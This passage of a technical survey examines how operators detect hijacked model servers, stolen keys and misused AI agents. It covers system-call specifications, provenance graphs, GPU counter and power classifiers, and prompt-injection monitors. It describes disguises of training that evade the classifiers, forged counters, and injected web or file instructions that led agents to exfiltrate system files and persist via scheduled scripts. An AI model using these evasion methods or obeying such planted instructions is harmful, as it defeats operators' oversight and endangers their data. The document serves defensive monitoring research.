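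They also expected to miss an intruder who used another person's account, and suggested user profiles to detect this. Someone with a stolen API key is in the same position as that intruder.

### Writing the rules down for a model server

A detector that learns from examples will treat rare but legitimate behaviour as suspicious. Written rules avoid this because the rule writer can allow something that happens once a year. *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs* (Ko, 1995) describes how to write such rules from a program's purpose and the site's security policy. The rule writer doesn't need to know the program's weaknesses beforehand, which helps because they are often subtle.

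Ko's group built a prototype monitor and wrote specifications for the Unix programs that had caused the most trouble. The prototype immediately detected several attacks, but these were already known, so the test is better evidence that the monitor works than that the group could anticipate unfamiliar misuse.

Unlike the sequence method, a specification can refer to a system call's arguments, such as a file name or a machine's address. This matters for a model server because many of the useful rules are about addresses. The following is a plausible specification for a server that runs one downloadable model for a company's staff. Requests reach it through a gateway, a separate program that checks each caller's key.

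| Activity | What the server may do | Misuse that would break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | Start its own worker processes and nothing else | An intruder opens a shell or installs an agent |
| Reading files | Read its program files, its configuration and the model's weights | An intruder searches for passwords and keys |
| Writing files | Write to one log folder and one cache folder | An intruder installs software or replaces the weights |
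| Incoming connections | Accept them on one port, from the gateway only | Strangers use a server left open to the internet |
| Outgoing connections | Contact the company's log collector only | An intruder copies out the weights or takes instructions from outside |
| User account | Run under one account without administrator rights | An intruder gains control of the machine |
| Workload | Handle only requests that also appear in the gateway's log | Someone bypasses the gateway from inside the network |

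An operator can write this down because a model server runs only a few programs, listens on a fixed port, repeats the same calls and contacts known destinations. The operator can check every rule except the last from system calls or network records, without reading any prompts.

Even so, the first draft would probably raise false alarms. When they load, some serving programs start a compiler to generate code for the GPU, and some download the model's weights from the internet. The operator would have to allow these actions during start-up or do the work in advance on another machine. Administrators also open shells to repair servers, and the monitor cannot distinguish an approved repair from an intrusion without access to maintenance records. Because these alarms have identifiable causes, an operator can remove many of them by correcting one rule.

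The specification also covers only the program it describes. If an intruder installs a second model server beside the first, the first may still follow every rule. The operator therefore needs a rule for the whole machine, such as a list of the programs allowed to use its GPUs. No rule in the table would detect a thief who uses an employee's key to reach the server through the gateway.

### Why the same approach fails on a general-purpose agent

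The same kind of specification for an agent that writes software must let the agent open a shell to run tests. It must also let the agent install packages, which means downloading and running other people's code. The agent may need to contact a website it has never visited, since a package's documentation could be anywhere. A specification this broad would also permit most of what an intruder would do.

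*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in a login module. The instruction is clear to a person, but it does not determine which files the agent will read or which programs it will run. An analyst can read the source code of ordinary software to find out what it might do, but an agent in effect writes part of its program while it is running. The paper adds that a rule that covers only one expected tool fails when the agent reaches the same goal with different tools.

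An agent that writes a data-analysis script and a hijacked agent that writes a malicious one may look identical in their system calls. Ordinary software can also resemble an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the term "behavioural twin" for a program that acts just like an agent but communicates with a service that isn't an AI model.

An operator may be unable to list everything a coding agent is allowed to do, but can still write rules against some things it should never do, such as reading another project's keys, creating cloud accounts or switching off the monitor. These rules produce few false alarms if legitimate tasks never require those actions. They catch only the misuse that someone thought of, so they are closer to signatures than to a full specification.

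The operator can also narrow what the agent is allowed to do. An agent that sorts invoices might need one folder, one database and no shell, so its specification would be almost as short as the model server's. A coding agent could work in a sealed environment and install packages only from an approved collection. Each restriction makes monitoring easier but rules out some useful tasks, so the main difficulty is the breadth of the agent's permissions rather than the presence of a language model, which matters less.

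### Tracing causes with provenance graphs

A provenance graph records the history of an event, which often clarifies an event that is ambiguous on its own. Its points are processes, files and network connections, and its arrows show how one could have influenced another, such as when a process starts another process, reads or writes a file, or receives data from a connection. An analyst follows the arrows backwards from a suspicious event to find its origin, and forwards to find what else it affected. Samuel King and Peter Chen used this method in *Backtracking Intrusions* (2003) to reconstruct how an intruder had entered a machine.

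An event can affect only later events. If a program contacted a website at 11 a.m. and read a file at noon, the file's contents cannot have affected the contact. If it contacted the website at 1 p.m. instead, they could have, though the graph does not prove that they did.

A healthy model server has a simple graph. Requests arrive from the gateway, the server reads the weights, and replies and log entries go out. If the server started a shell, the shell would form a new branch containing everything the intruder did from it. The graph is less useful for identifying which request caused the break-in. Because one long-running process has received data from every caller, every request is a possible cause.

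Agents have a similar problem. In an invented example, an agent reads 40 web pages and documents, then starts a shell that reads a key file and sends data to an unfamiliar site. The graph clearly connects these last steps, but it also has a path to the shell from each of the 40 sources, only one of which contained the planted instructions. The operating system records that the agent received the text, but not how the text influenced the model.

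Zheng and colleagues try to supply part of this missing connection. Their tool collects the model's replies as well as system calls. To link them, it traces each process back to the agent that started it, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and compares file names, web addresses and commands in the reply with the arguments of later system calls. They claim that these signals together definitively establish cause. That seems too strong, because two events can be close in time by coincidence and the same file name can appear for more than one reason. Still, if a command appears word for word in a reply and runs a moment later, that is good evidence that the reply caused it.

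This still does not cover the step from the model's input to its output. An analyst can inspect the prompt for planted instructions, but that means interpreting its content, which the older methods avoided. The inspection also requires keeping customers' text.

On shared compute, a graph may be most useful after another detector has raised an alert. It can group hundreds of related alerts into one case and show whether a new process came from an approved deployment or an unfamiliar login. If a thief uses a stolen key elsewhere, the victim's host supplies no graph. Account records might show who created the key and when, but not how it leaked or what the thief does with the model's replies.

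### Why learned detectors rarely reached operational use

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why researchers had published so many machine-learned anomaly detectors for networks while operators used so few. Machine learning was already successful at tasks such as product recommendation and spam filtering. They argued that intrusion detection differs from these tasks in several ways, and some of their reasons apply more to AI workloads than others do.

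Machine learning works best when it has to recognise more of something it has already seen. A spam filter learns from large numbers of spam and legitimate messages, but an anomaly detector usually has only normal activity to learn from. That would be enough if the examples covered every kind of legitimate activity, but real networks constantly produce harmless activity that the detector has not seen before.

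This objection does not apply to part of the GPU problem. A classifier that distinguishes training from inference can learn from many examples of each, as Rahman and Tajdari's did. But there are no such distinguishing examples of hijacked inference, because it is the same computation as authorised inference.

Sommer and Paxson's second reason was that errors do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion may be very expensive. This also applies to AI workloads, where a false alarm can do more harm than wasting an analyst's time if it triggers an automatic response that shuts down a paying customer's service.

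They also described a "semantic gap" between detecting something unusual and explaining what it means to the operator. An alert that an agent has contacted a new website is accurate, but the analyst still needs to know whether the task required it, and the answer depends on local policy. Zheng and colleagues use the same phrase for the distance between an agent's purpose and its system calls. Both gaps are wide for agents but narrower for model servers, where an analyst can tell from an alert such as "the server started a shell" what happened and which rule it broke.

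Another of their reasons was that network traffic is much less regular than people expect, even within one organisation, so it is hard to learn a stable picture of normal traffic. Model servers and agents differ most on this point. A model server's destinations and programs change little, although its volume of requests may vary a lot. An agent's destinations, programs and volume can all change with the next instruction.

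Finally, Sommer and Paxson thought these detectors were very hard to evaluate properly. Organisations rarely share network records, which may contain private information, and artificial data lack the variety of real traffic. The problem is worse for AI telemetry, because the most informative logs contain customers' prompts, files and messages. Researchers can create hijackings in a laboratory but cannot easily reproduce the variety of a cloud provider's legitimate customers.

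They still saw a place for machine learning in intrusion detection, but advised researchers to choose a narrow target, state which attacks they want to find and understand why the detector makes its decisions. A detector for unauthorised training on servers reserved for inference fits that advice well, while one meant to find any abnormal behaviour by any agent is too broad.

### An attack that stays within normal behaviour

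All these methods compare activity with some definition of what is acceptable, so they miss an intruder who can achieve the goal within that definition. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) presents a way to analyse how well a detector resists such mimicry and demonstrates the weakness on a published detector. If a mimicry attack gets the same score as legitimate activity, lowering the threshold does not help, because the detector would have to flag the legitimate activity too.

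Let N be all the behaviour that the detector accepts, and let G be all the behaviour that would give the intruder what they want. An attack that stays within the overlap of N and G goes undetected. If the sets do not overlap, the intruder must either give up or do something detectable. The operator can reduce the overlap by making N smaller, but this means more false alarms or fewer permitted tasks.

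The actions needed to take over a machine through its model server may overlap little with the server's normal behavior, since serving a model does not involve starting programs or searching for passwords. A thief who only wants free answers can blend in much more easily, because running inference is the server's normal job. That thief only has to avoid breaking the rules on identity, location and volume. Spending limits remain useful because they cap the loss even if nobody detects the theft.

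An agent with broad permissions has a large N that includes many harmful actions. If the agent may read a company's files and send email, it can send a confidential file to the wrong person using only permitted steps. Detecting such misuse requires a description of the specific task, including who should receive the file.

The table compares the methods on the two targets, and on stolen keys where the victim has only API and account logs.

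| Method | What it assumes | Model server | Agent | Stolen key, hosted API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical profiles | Each user has steady habits that an intruder will not share | Partly: holds for regular callers, less well for bursts of work | Weakly: habits change with the task | Partly: works on API logs if the owner's use is steady |
| System-call sequences | A program's calls have a consistent order, and an attack disturbs it | Mostly, if the monitor can separate simultaneous requests; does not expose unauthorised inference | No: the agent may start almost any program | No: the thief runs nothing on the victim's host |
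| Written specification | Someone can list what the program may do, and misuse falls outside the list | Yes for break-ins and direct access by strangers; no for a valid key used through the gateway | Only for narrow jobs, or as a list of prohibited actions | Partly: the owner can set permitted addresses, models and spending, but not rules for a host |
| Provenance graphs | The records connect causes to effects without too many false links | Mostly: new branches stand out, but the request responsible may be unclear | Partly: actions are traceable, but the text that prompted them may not be | No: only account records remain |
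| Machine-learned anomaly detection | Past data cover normal activity, and hijackings look different | Partly: best for a narrow task such as finding unauthorised training | Weakly: new legitimate behaviour is common | Partly: depends on a regular owner and an unusual thief |

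## Laboratory tests of GPU counters and power measurements

Recognising whether a GPU is training a model is the sort of narrow task that Sommer and Paxson recommended for machine learning. Most researchers who have recently tested this want to enforce future limits on AI training rather than detect hijacking. Their results apply to hijacking when the intruder's work differs in type from the approved work, such as mining on an AI cluster, training on machines reserved for inference, or running a model server on machines reserved for training.

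### Early work on miners and unapproved programs

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining Using HPC*, trained classifiers to recognise covert mining from hardware performance counters, which tally events inside a processor, such as completed instructions. Mining software continuously repeats one short calculation, so its counts form a distinctive pattern. Gangwal and colleagues expected that a miner could obscure this pattern by mining less, but would then earn less.

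Zou and colleagues (2020) used recurrent neural networks, which process a series of measurements in order, to separate illicit programs from authorised ones on supercomputers with GPUs. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published labelled recordings of jobs on an MIT cluster so that different groups could test their classifiers on the same data.

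Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024) examined program files rather than program behaviour, matching executables with fuzzy hashes, which are short fingerprints that are similar for similar files. This could identify a slightly altered copy of a known mining program. It would reveal less about AI jobs, because many of them run the same Python interpreter, whose fingerprint is the same whether the script trains or serves a model.

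### What training does that inference does not

Training has three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes some text and makes predictions, much as it does in inference. In the backward pass, the GPU calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error in those predictions. The optimizer update then changes the weights.

The table gives approximate figures for a model with 8 billion weights and a batch of 4,096 tokens. It uses the rule of thumb that the forward pass takes two operations per weight per token and the backward pass takes four.

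| Phase | Arithmetic operations | What limits its speed | Part of inference? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Forward pass | 66 trillion | Mostly arithmetic | Yes |
| Backward pass | 131 trillion | Mostly arithmetic | No |
| Optimizer update | About 0.1 trillion | Memory | No |

Updating the weights during training takes little arithmetic, but the GPU has to read and rewrite every weight. Its arithmetic units spend much of that time waiting for memory, so the chip draws less power. Training therefore tends to produce a repeating pattern of high power draw followed by a short dip. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update was the most distinctive feature of training in their power recordings.

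Rahman and Tajdari emphasise energy instead. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference for the same number of tokens, and they argue that nobody can train the model without this extra arithmetic. That's true, but an operator can only use the difference directly if they know how many tokens the GPU has processed. A server that reads 12,288 tokens of customers' prompts does about as much arithmetic as a training run on 4,096 tokens. Without a token count, the pattern of energy use over time is better evidence than the total.

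### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

Rahman and Tajdari sampled the nine NVML counters described earlier every second during 1,404 runs, which totaled about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 421 of them disguised, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, mining, video processing and idle GPUs. The runs covered nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200, and some used eight GPUs at once.

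They divided the recordings into overlapping 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, such as the average power draw, how much it varied, and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals. They then trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree classifies a window through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the forest combines the results into a probability. With 400 trees, it classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly. Accuracy hardly fell with five-second windows, so a monitor of this kind could raise an alert within seconds.

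Rahman and Tajdari present the 98.2 per cent figure as a result for undisguised work, but it covers 1,396 runs, and only 983 runs in the collection were undisguised. The figure must therefore include disguised training, and the forest had probably trained on other examples of the same disguises.

The false-positive rate was 3.06 per cent, which would produce far too many false alerts in the 10,000-GPU fleet discussed earlier. The collection is also too small to show that any detector is good enough for such a fleet. Only 537 of its runs did no training. A detector's results for windows from the same run tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of independent tests is closer to 537 than to the number of windows. If a detector makes no mistakes in n independent tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence, or 0.56 per cent for 537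 tests. Showing that the rate was below 0.02 per cent, roughly the level required for the fleet, would take about 15,000 legitimate runs with no false alarms.

The classifier transferred well to new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it scored 100 per cent on eight of the nine and at least 99.4 per cent on the B200. These scores are mostly better than the 95 to 100 per cent it scored when trained and tested on a single GPU model, probably because the single-GPU test used different workloads for training and testing. In the cross-GPU test, many of the same workloads ran on several GPU models, so the classifier had already seen much of what it was tested on.

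Variety in the training data mattered a lot. A classifier trained on just one consumer GPU was often right less than half the time on data-centre GPUs. For a cloud provider, unfamiliar customers' jobs are probably a bigger concern than unfamiliar chips. The closest test of that problem held out one ordinary workload at a time, and average accuracy was 97.6 per cent, but it covered only the kinds of work that the two researchers chose to include.

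### Training disguised as something else

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they designed new ways to disguise training, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained it with the new examples. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the classifier would perform on a new family, they trained it on the other families and tested it on the one left out.

| Round | Broad class of disguise | Detected after training on no disguises | Detected after training on other disguises only |
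|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the GPU works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combining methods on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
| 5 | Using knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

The ranges show the least and most successful disguises in each class. A classifier trained only on ordinary work is easy to fool, since at least one disguise escaped it completely. Training on some disguises helped it detect others. It detected a disguise every time once it had trained on examples of it, but this is little evidence that it would detect a new one invented by an intruder.

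Training across several GPUs was the hardest to hide, because the GPUs have to exchange gradients (the results of the backward pass) or pieces of the model, and this traffic also shows up in the counters. This helps regulators, since large models need many GPUs. It helps less against an intruder who has taken over a single GPU to adapt a small model.

On average across the families, the classifier detected 95.2 per cent of unseen disguises from the first four rounds, or 92.2 per cent with the fifth round included. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2 per cent, but that is the accuracy on the whole collection.) These averages overstate the security the classifier provides because they count every family equally, while an intruder who knew the results would choose the one hardest to detect, which the classifier caught only 43 per cent of the time.

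The fifth round assumed that the person hiding the training had a copy of the previous classifier. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario and compare it to someone infiltrating a regulator and stealing its software. But they have released their classifier publicly, so an operator who deployed it unchanged would give every intruder the same advantage.

Disguises slow training down, and Rahman and Tajdari think this would make them uneconomic for the largest models. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, four disguises reduced the rate of training by between 28 and 69 per cent. But a hijacker doesn't pay for the hardware, so the extra cost falls on the victim, and the main penalty for the hijacker is having to stay on the machine for longer.

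### When the host may falsify its counters

All these results assume that nobody has tampered with the counter readings. An intruder who controls the software that reads the counters could report made-up values or replay readings from an earlier, legitimate job. More training data would not fix this, because the classifier's input would still be false.

An independent power measurement is a simple check on GPU counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug at the wall for 49 workloads on a desktop computer. In ordinary work, an extra watt on the GPU added about 0.97 watts at the wall, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. A large mismatch could therefore expose false counters, but the typical error was 38 watts, so a small falsification would go undetected.

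The plug also detected the extra CPU work that some disguises caused, which the GPU counters missed. This work raised power use outside the GPU from the usual 70–80 watts to 180–230 watts. That is a useful clue on a desktop machine, but on a shared server, another tenant's work could just as easily raise the CPU's power draw.

#### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe on a single H200 instead of the counters, taking 10 million samples a second in five-second recordings. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work: 510 of training, 170 of inference and 250 of non-AI programs such as sorting and matrix multiplication. The AI recordings used 17 downloadable models with 4 to 21 billion weights.

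A random forest sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not trained on. Answering "training" every time would have scored 55 per cent. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy was still about 95 per cent, so a cheaper probe might be enough.

They also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. The next table shows how often the detector recognised the disguised workloads as training. The ranges reflect differences among the 17 models.

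| Broad class of disguise | Trained on no disguises | Trained on the other three disguises | Trained on all four, tested on a new model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rearranging the work | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the work down | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixing in inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Training only a small add-on, mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |

The last row resembles the hardest family in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. A small add-on has few weights, so its update is brief and produces a weaker signal in a recording that is mostly inference. The table also shows that the detector handles new models better than new disguises.

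Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that searches a recording for the dip caused by an update, instead of averaging over all five seconds. With this rule, the detector trained on the other three disguises caught 98 to 100 per cent of the hardest one. They had set the rule's threshold so that it caused no false alarms in their own undisguised recordings, but when they set it on some of those recordings and tested it on the rest, it added false alarms.

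Real model servers could add more, because Gargiulo and Kulp's "inference" recordings covered only prefill, the stage in which a server processes the whole prompt at once. The server then generates the reply one token at a time, which is called decoding. Decoding, like an optimizer update, requires little arithmetic for the amount of data it moves, so memory usually limits its speed. A server that switches between the two stages might produce dips that look like updates. The 97 per cent figure can't be assumed to apply to such a server until somebody records one.

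Magnetic sensors can also measure a GPU from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp cite *MagTracer* (2023), by Xiao, Li and colleagues, which detected cryptojacking from GPUs' magnetic signals. Like the current probe, a magnetic sensor requires physical access, so a data centre tenant would have to rely on the provider.

#### How much work a power meter can miss

Identifying the type of work a machine is running does not show how much of it there is. A hijacked machine may run an intruder's inference alongside approved inference, and the operator might try to detect the extra work from the machine's energy use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfectly accurate power meter could miss.

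The energy an operation uses is not fixed. It depends on the format of the numbers, their values, where they are stored and the chip's voltage. Suppose a machine declares 100 units of work, each unit can use 8 to 10 joules, and the rest of the machine uses 50 to 60 joules. The auditor must accept any total up to 1,060 joules, because the declared work and the rest of the machine could use that much. But they might actually use only 850 joules, which is 210 joules below the limit. If a hidden unit of work uses at least 5 joules, the machine could do up to 42 hidden units within the limit.

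In general, for declared work D, the energy limit is:

hidden work ≤ [(highest cost − lowest cost) × D + range of other energy use] / lowest cost of hidden work

The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. Kimpson and colleagues measured the quantities on NVIDIA A100s and expressed the result as a share of what the machine could do running the declared type of work full-time. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times that capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy hid work equal to at least 0.41 times the capacity. With the strictest extra checks, including repeating the declared work under the same operating conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 0.059 times the capacity.

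These limits assume an owner who controls everything on the machine. A hijacker normally can't decide how efficiently a customer's approved work runs, so Kimpson and colleagues probably overstate how much a hijacker could hide. Even so, a hijacker who adds 5 per cent to a busy server's work would be hard to detect from energy use alone, because a day of longer prompts could add as much.

### Timing the GPU with puzzles

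An operator who cannot trust a machine's reports can give its GPU a task and time how long it takes. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, for cases where both the host computer and the GPU may be under hostile control. A GPU busy with other work should take longer to solve a puzzle, and one whose memory is full cannot also hold a large block of test data.

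Three of the tests are computing puzzles. In the first, the GPU makes repeated guesses until it finds an input with a rare property, as in cryptocurrency mining. In the second, it does a long series of calculations in which each depends on the one before, so extra processors don't make it faster. The third uses large matrix multiplications, which use the same arithmetic units as an AI model. On an older GPU, the T4, guessing puzzles took longer when a small language model was running and longer still with a larger one. Matrix puzzles slowed down in a similar way on an H100.

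Guessing takes a random amount of time, so one slow answer is weak evidence of a slowdown. The solution times follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the average time over n puzzles has a standard error of about 1/√n of the mean. An operator would need about 400 puzzles to detect a 10 per cent slowdown at two standard errors. The step-by-step puzzles had much more consistent times and would need fewer repetitions.

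The fourth test checks memory by having the operator place 60 gigabytes of random data in the GPU's own memory, enough to fill most of a standard H100. At unpredictable times, the operator sends a new random number, and the GPU has to combine it with parts of the stored data and return the result. If another program has pushed the data out to the host's ordinary memory, the GPU must fetch it over a slower connection. Monfared and colleagues found that this added more than 350 milliseconds, and that response times with and without the extra fetch did not overlap. The test detected a model with 72 billion weights because the model took up so much memory that some of the test data moved out, which delayed the response.

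Running the three computing puzzles continuously uses power and slows legitimate work. The memory test uses little power but takes up most of the GPU's memory. That might be acceptable on a GPU that should be idle, where any large model would be suspicious, but a GPU that is supposed to serve a large model would have no room for the test data.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure false-positive or false-negative rates, or test whether the puzzles can distinguish training from inference. A late answer means only that something else was using the GPU, which on shared hardware could be another customer's legitimate job.

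### What signed counters would add

Ordinary counters would be more useful if an operator could verify the source of the readings. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements for this: the monitor must read the counters by a route that the machine's software cannot alter, the GPU must sign the readings, and the machine must prove that it is running the correct monitoring software.

To get a signed reading, the operator could send the GPU a fresh random number. Protected circuitry would take the readings, attach the random number and sign both with a secret key that ordinary software cannot reach. The operator would then check the signature. An intruder without the key could not change the readings, or replay old ones, because old readings contain the wrong random number. If no signed reading arrived, the operator could treat the gap as an alert, although network faults would cause gaps too.

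According to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 has no sealed log of its activity, and someone with enough control of the host can reset, forge or suppress its counters. NVIDIA offers a confidential-computing mode that encrypts a customer's work and checks the identity of the hardware, but it doesn't guarantee a trustworthy account of how the GPU was used. Researchers have also broken several trusted execution environments, the protected areas of a processor that might otherwise run the monitor. Gloria Z's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026) says it remains unclear whether the security assumptions behind these environments are acceptable.

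Cloud providers need signed counters less urgently than regulators do, because tenants usually can't tamper with readings taken from the host. Signatures would help most where the tenant runs the GPU's driver or an intruder has taken over the host. They would only make the readings authentic. Every disguise in Rahman and Tajdari's experiment changed the computation and left the counters accurate, so signed counters would have been just as susceptible.

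### Looking inside inference

The distinction between training and inference is coarse, and most model servers run only inference. Two projects have tried to learn more about the inference itself from hardware measurements.

In *Wave*, Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used detailed performance counters to check the size of a model. A model's dimensions determine how much arithmetic and data movement each step needs, so the counters can be used to detect a false claim about its size. The released software, sept-usc's *Wave*, includes tests with claimed sizes 25 per cent below and above the real one. It covers two consumer GPUs and the H100.

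Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE is 87 to 93 per cent accurate, but it causes the 1,200 to 5,300 per cent slowdown mentioned earlier. A reply that normally takes one second would take between 13 and 54 seconds, so an operator could use WAVE only for occasional inspections. An inspection might reveal that an intruder had replaced an approved model with a much larger one, but it would not expose a thief who used the approved model, because the model's size would match what was claimed.

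In *ROUTESCAN*, Lv, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to judge the content of requests without reading them. Their method works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. A router in the model selects a few experts to process each token, so a question about chemistry may use a different mix from a question about poetry. The GPU starts more threads (small parallel tasks) for an expert that receives more tokens, so the thread counts show how the router distributed the prompt's tokens.

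RouteScan converts those counts into a share for each expert and adds a few measures of how evenly the work was spread. It then uses logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of these values into a probability, to estimate whether the prompt is harmful. To keep the detector from relying on the form of a question, Lv and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one that had the same structure but different key words.

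The researchers tested four models on two types of GPU, each time leaving one collection of harmful prompts out of the training data. The area under the ROC curve was always above 0.91. In the hardest case, the detector classified about 85 per cent of prompts correctly at its standard threshold. That test used similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Harmful prompts would be much rarer on a real service, so precision would be much lower.

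Lv and colleagues also tested how much customer content the thread counts would reveal. Using artificial medical prompts, they could not recover any exact name, date or other sensitive detail. But the counts gave some indication of whether a prompt concerned cancer, with an area under the curve of about 0.75 on kinds of prompt not used in training. GPU telemetry this detailed is less private than NVML's nine counters.

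RouteScan does not determine whether a user is authorised, because a thief may ask for help with homework and an authorised security researcher may ask about malware. It also needs separate readings for each request, which an operator may not be able to get when a server batches many customers' prompts together.

### Authorised and stolen inference

Together, these experiments provide good evidence that GPU and power readings can distinguish training from inference, and AI work from mining and other computation, at least under laboratory conditions. None of them compares authorised inference with stolen inference on the same model. Their labels describe the type of work or the content of the prompt, not who sent the request.

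A direct test would need to compare legitimate callers with thieves using the same model on the same server. The GPU readings could differ only if the requests did, for instance if the thieves sent longer prompts or worked at night. The server's request log would show those differences more clearly, along with the key each caller used.

GPU readings could still help when somebody bypasses the log. If a company's gateway records 1,000 requests in an hour, and each normally keeps the GPU busy for two seconds, the operator would expect about 2,000 seconds of work. If the GPU was busy for 2,600 seconds, unlogged work may have used the other 600. The estimate would have to allow for longer replies and for the time saved by batching, so normal variation could easily hide a small theft. The comparison would also miss a thief with a valid key, whose requests would be in the log.

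## Laboratory tests of detectors that watch processes and connections

GPU readings show what kind of work a machine is doing, but not which program requested it. Records of processes and connections can identify the program, the files it opened and the addresses it contacted. They don't show why an agent acted, which is the semantic gap described earlier. The owner's prompt and the model's reply would usually explain this, but they are encrypted as they cross the network. Several recent projects therefore try to record prompts and replies together with the system calls.

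### Capturing prompts before encryption

AgentSight, the monitor that Zheng and colleagues built, does this without any change to the agent's code. It works in five steps:

1. An agent passes each request as plain text to a library such as OpenSSL, which encrypts it. An eBPF probe on the library copies the text just before encryption, and another copies the model's reply just after decryption.
2. Models usually send long replies in fragments, so a separate program joins them together.
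3. More probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter in the kernel, the core of the operating system, discards everything except the activity of the agent and its descendants (the processes it started, the processes those started, and so on).
4. AgentSight matches replies to actions using the signals described earlier: process ancestry, a delay of at most half a second, and names or commands that appear in both.
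5. It sends the combined record to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

In the main test, Zheng and colleagues told a coding agent to download and build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server, and the agent followed the instruction. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task and reported an attack with high confidence.

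The other two tests concerned wasted effort. In one, an agent kept repeating a failing web search. In the other, a team of six coding agents lost time waiting for files their teammates had locked.

One detected attack gives almost no information about the detection rate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for one success in one trial runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent. Zheng and colleagues did not report a false-positive rate. The last step is most likely to perform worse when attacks are rare. *HIDBench* (2026) tested language models on three public collections of provenance graphs and found that they became much worse at detecting attacks as harmless background activity increased. It concluded that current models are better suited to sorting and investigating alerts than to being the main detector.

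### Labels that remain after the agent has exited

Suppose a hijacked agent writes a script and schedules it to run every hour. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so it is not a descendant of the agent, and it runs long after the half-second limit. AgentSight's matching rules would not connect the script to the reply that caused it.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by labelling everything the agent touches. Their tool captures prompts as AgentSight does, but a kernel probe also recognises each new prompt and numbers it. A new process inherits its parent's number. When a numbered process writes to a file, the tool stores the number with the file's identity, and a process that later opens or runs the file receives it. Network connections can also pass on numbers.

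The scheduled script would get a number when the agent wrote it and pass that number to the process that ran the script an hour later. An analyst could search for the number and find the original prompt, the script and any connection the script made.

To keep numbers from eventually spreading to most of the machine, AgentLoupe starts a new number for each independent prompt, links it to the old one, and stops older numbers from replacing newer ones. Like a path in a provenance graph, a shared number still shows only that one event could have influenced another.

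Bao and colleagues tested two attacks. One used a scheduled script like the one above. In the other, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a file of standing instructions, and a later session read the file and followed the instruction. AgentLoupe traced both attacks back to the original prompt, and its own language-model analyst rated both as serious, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90.

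This improves reach, but the evidence is thin. Bao and colleagues argued from AgentSight's design that it would have missed both attacks, but did not report running it on them. They also acknowledge that they have not measured how often labels spread too far or fail to spread.

They did time both monitors with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Zheng and colleagues had also used. The table shows how much longer similar tasks took with each monitor running.

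| Task | AgentSight, timed by Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, timed by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surveying a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a program | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

The figures in the first column are averages of three runs, and those in the others are averages of five. An agent's running time varies from run to run, so differences of a point or two mean little. Labelling does seem to add time, however. With it switched off, AgentLoupe added no measurable time to compiling, which involves many files and processes.

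### How much each kind of record adds

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 4,047 agent sessions, some of them attacks, to test how often an operator needs both kinds of record, which case studies cannot show. For each session they saved the system calls, the prompt, the list of available tools and the transcript of what the agent wrote and did. They recorded the system calls with strace, an older tracing tool, instead of eBPF.

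They then gave ten detectors the system calls alone, the agent's own records alone, or both. The next table shows the average area under the ROC curve (0.5 is no better than guessing) for four of the twelve kinds of attack.

| Attack | Agent's own records | System calls | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A tool secretly copies passwords or keys into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| A tool reads passwords or keys directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
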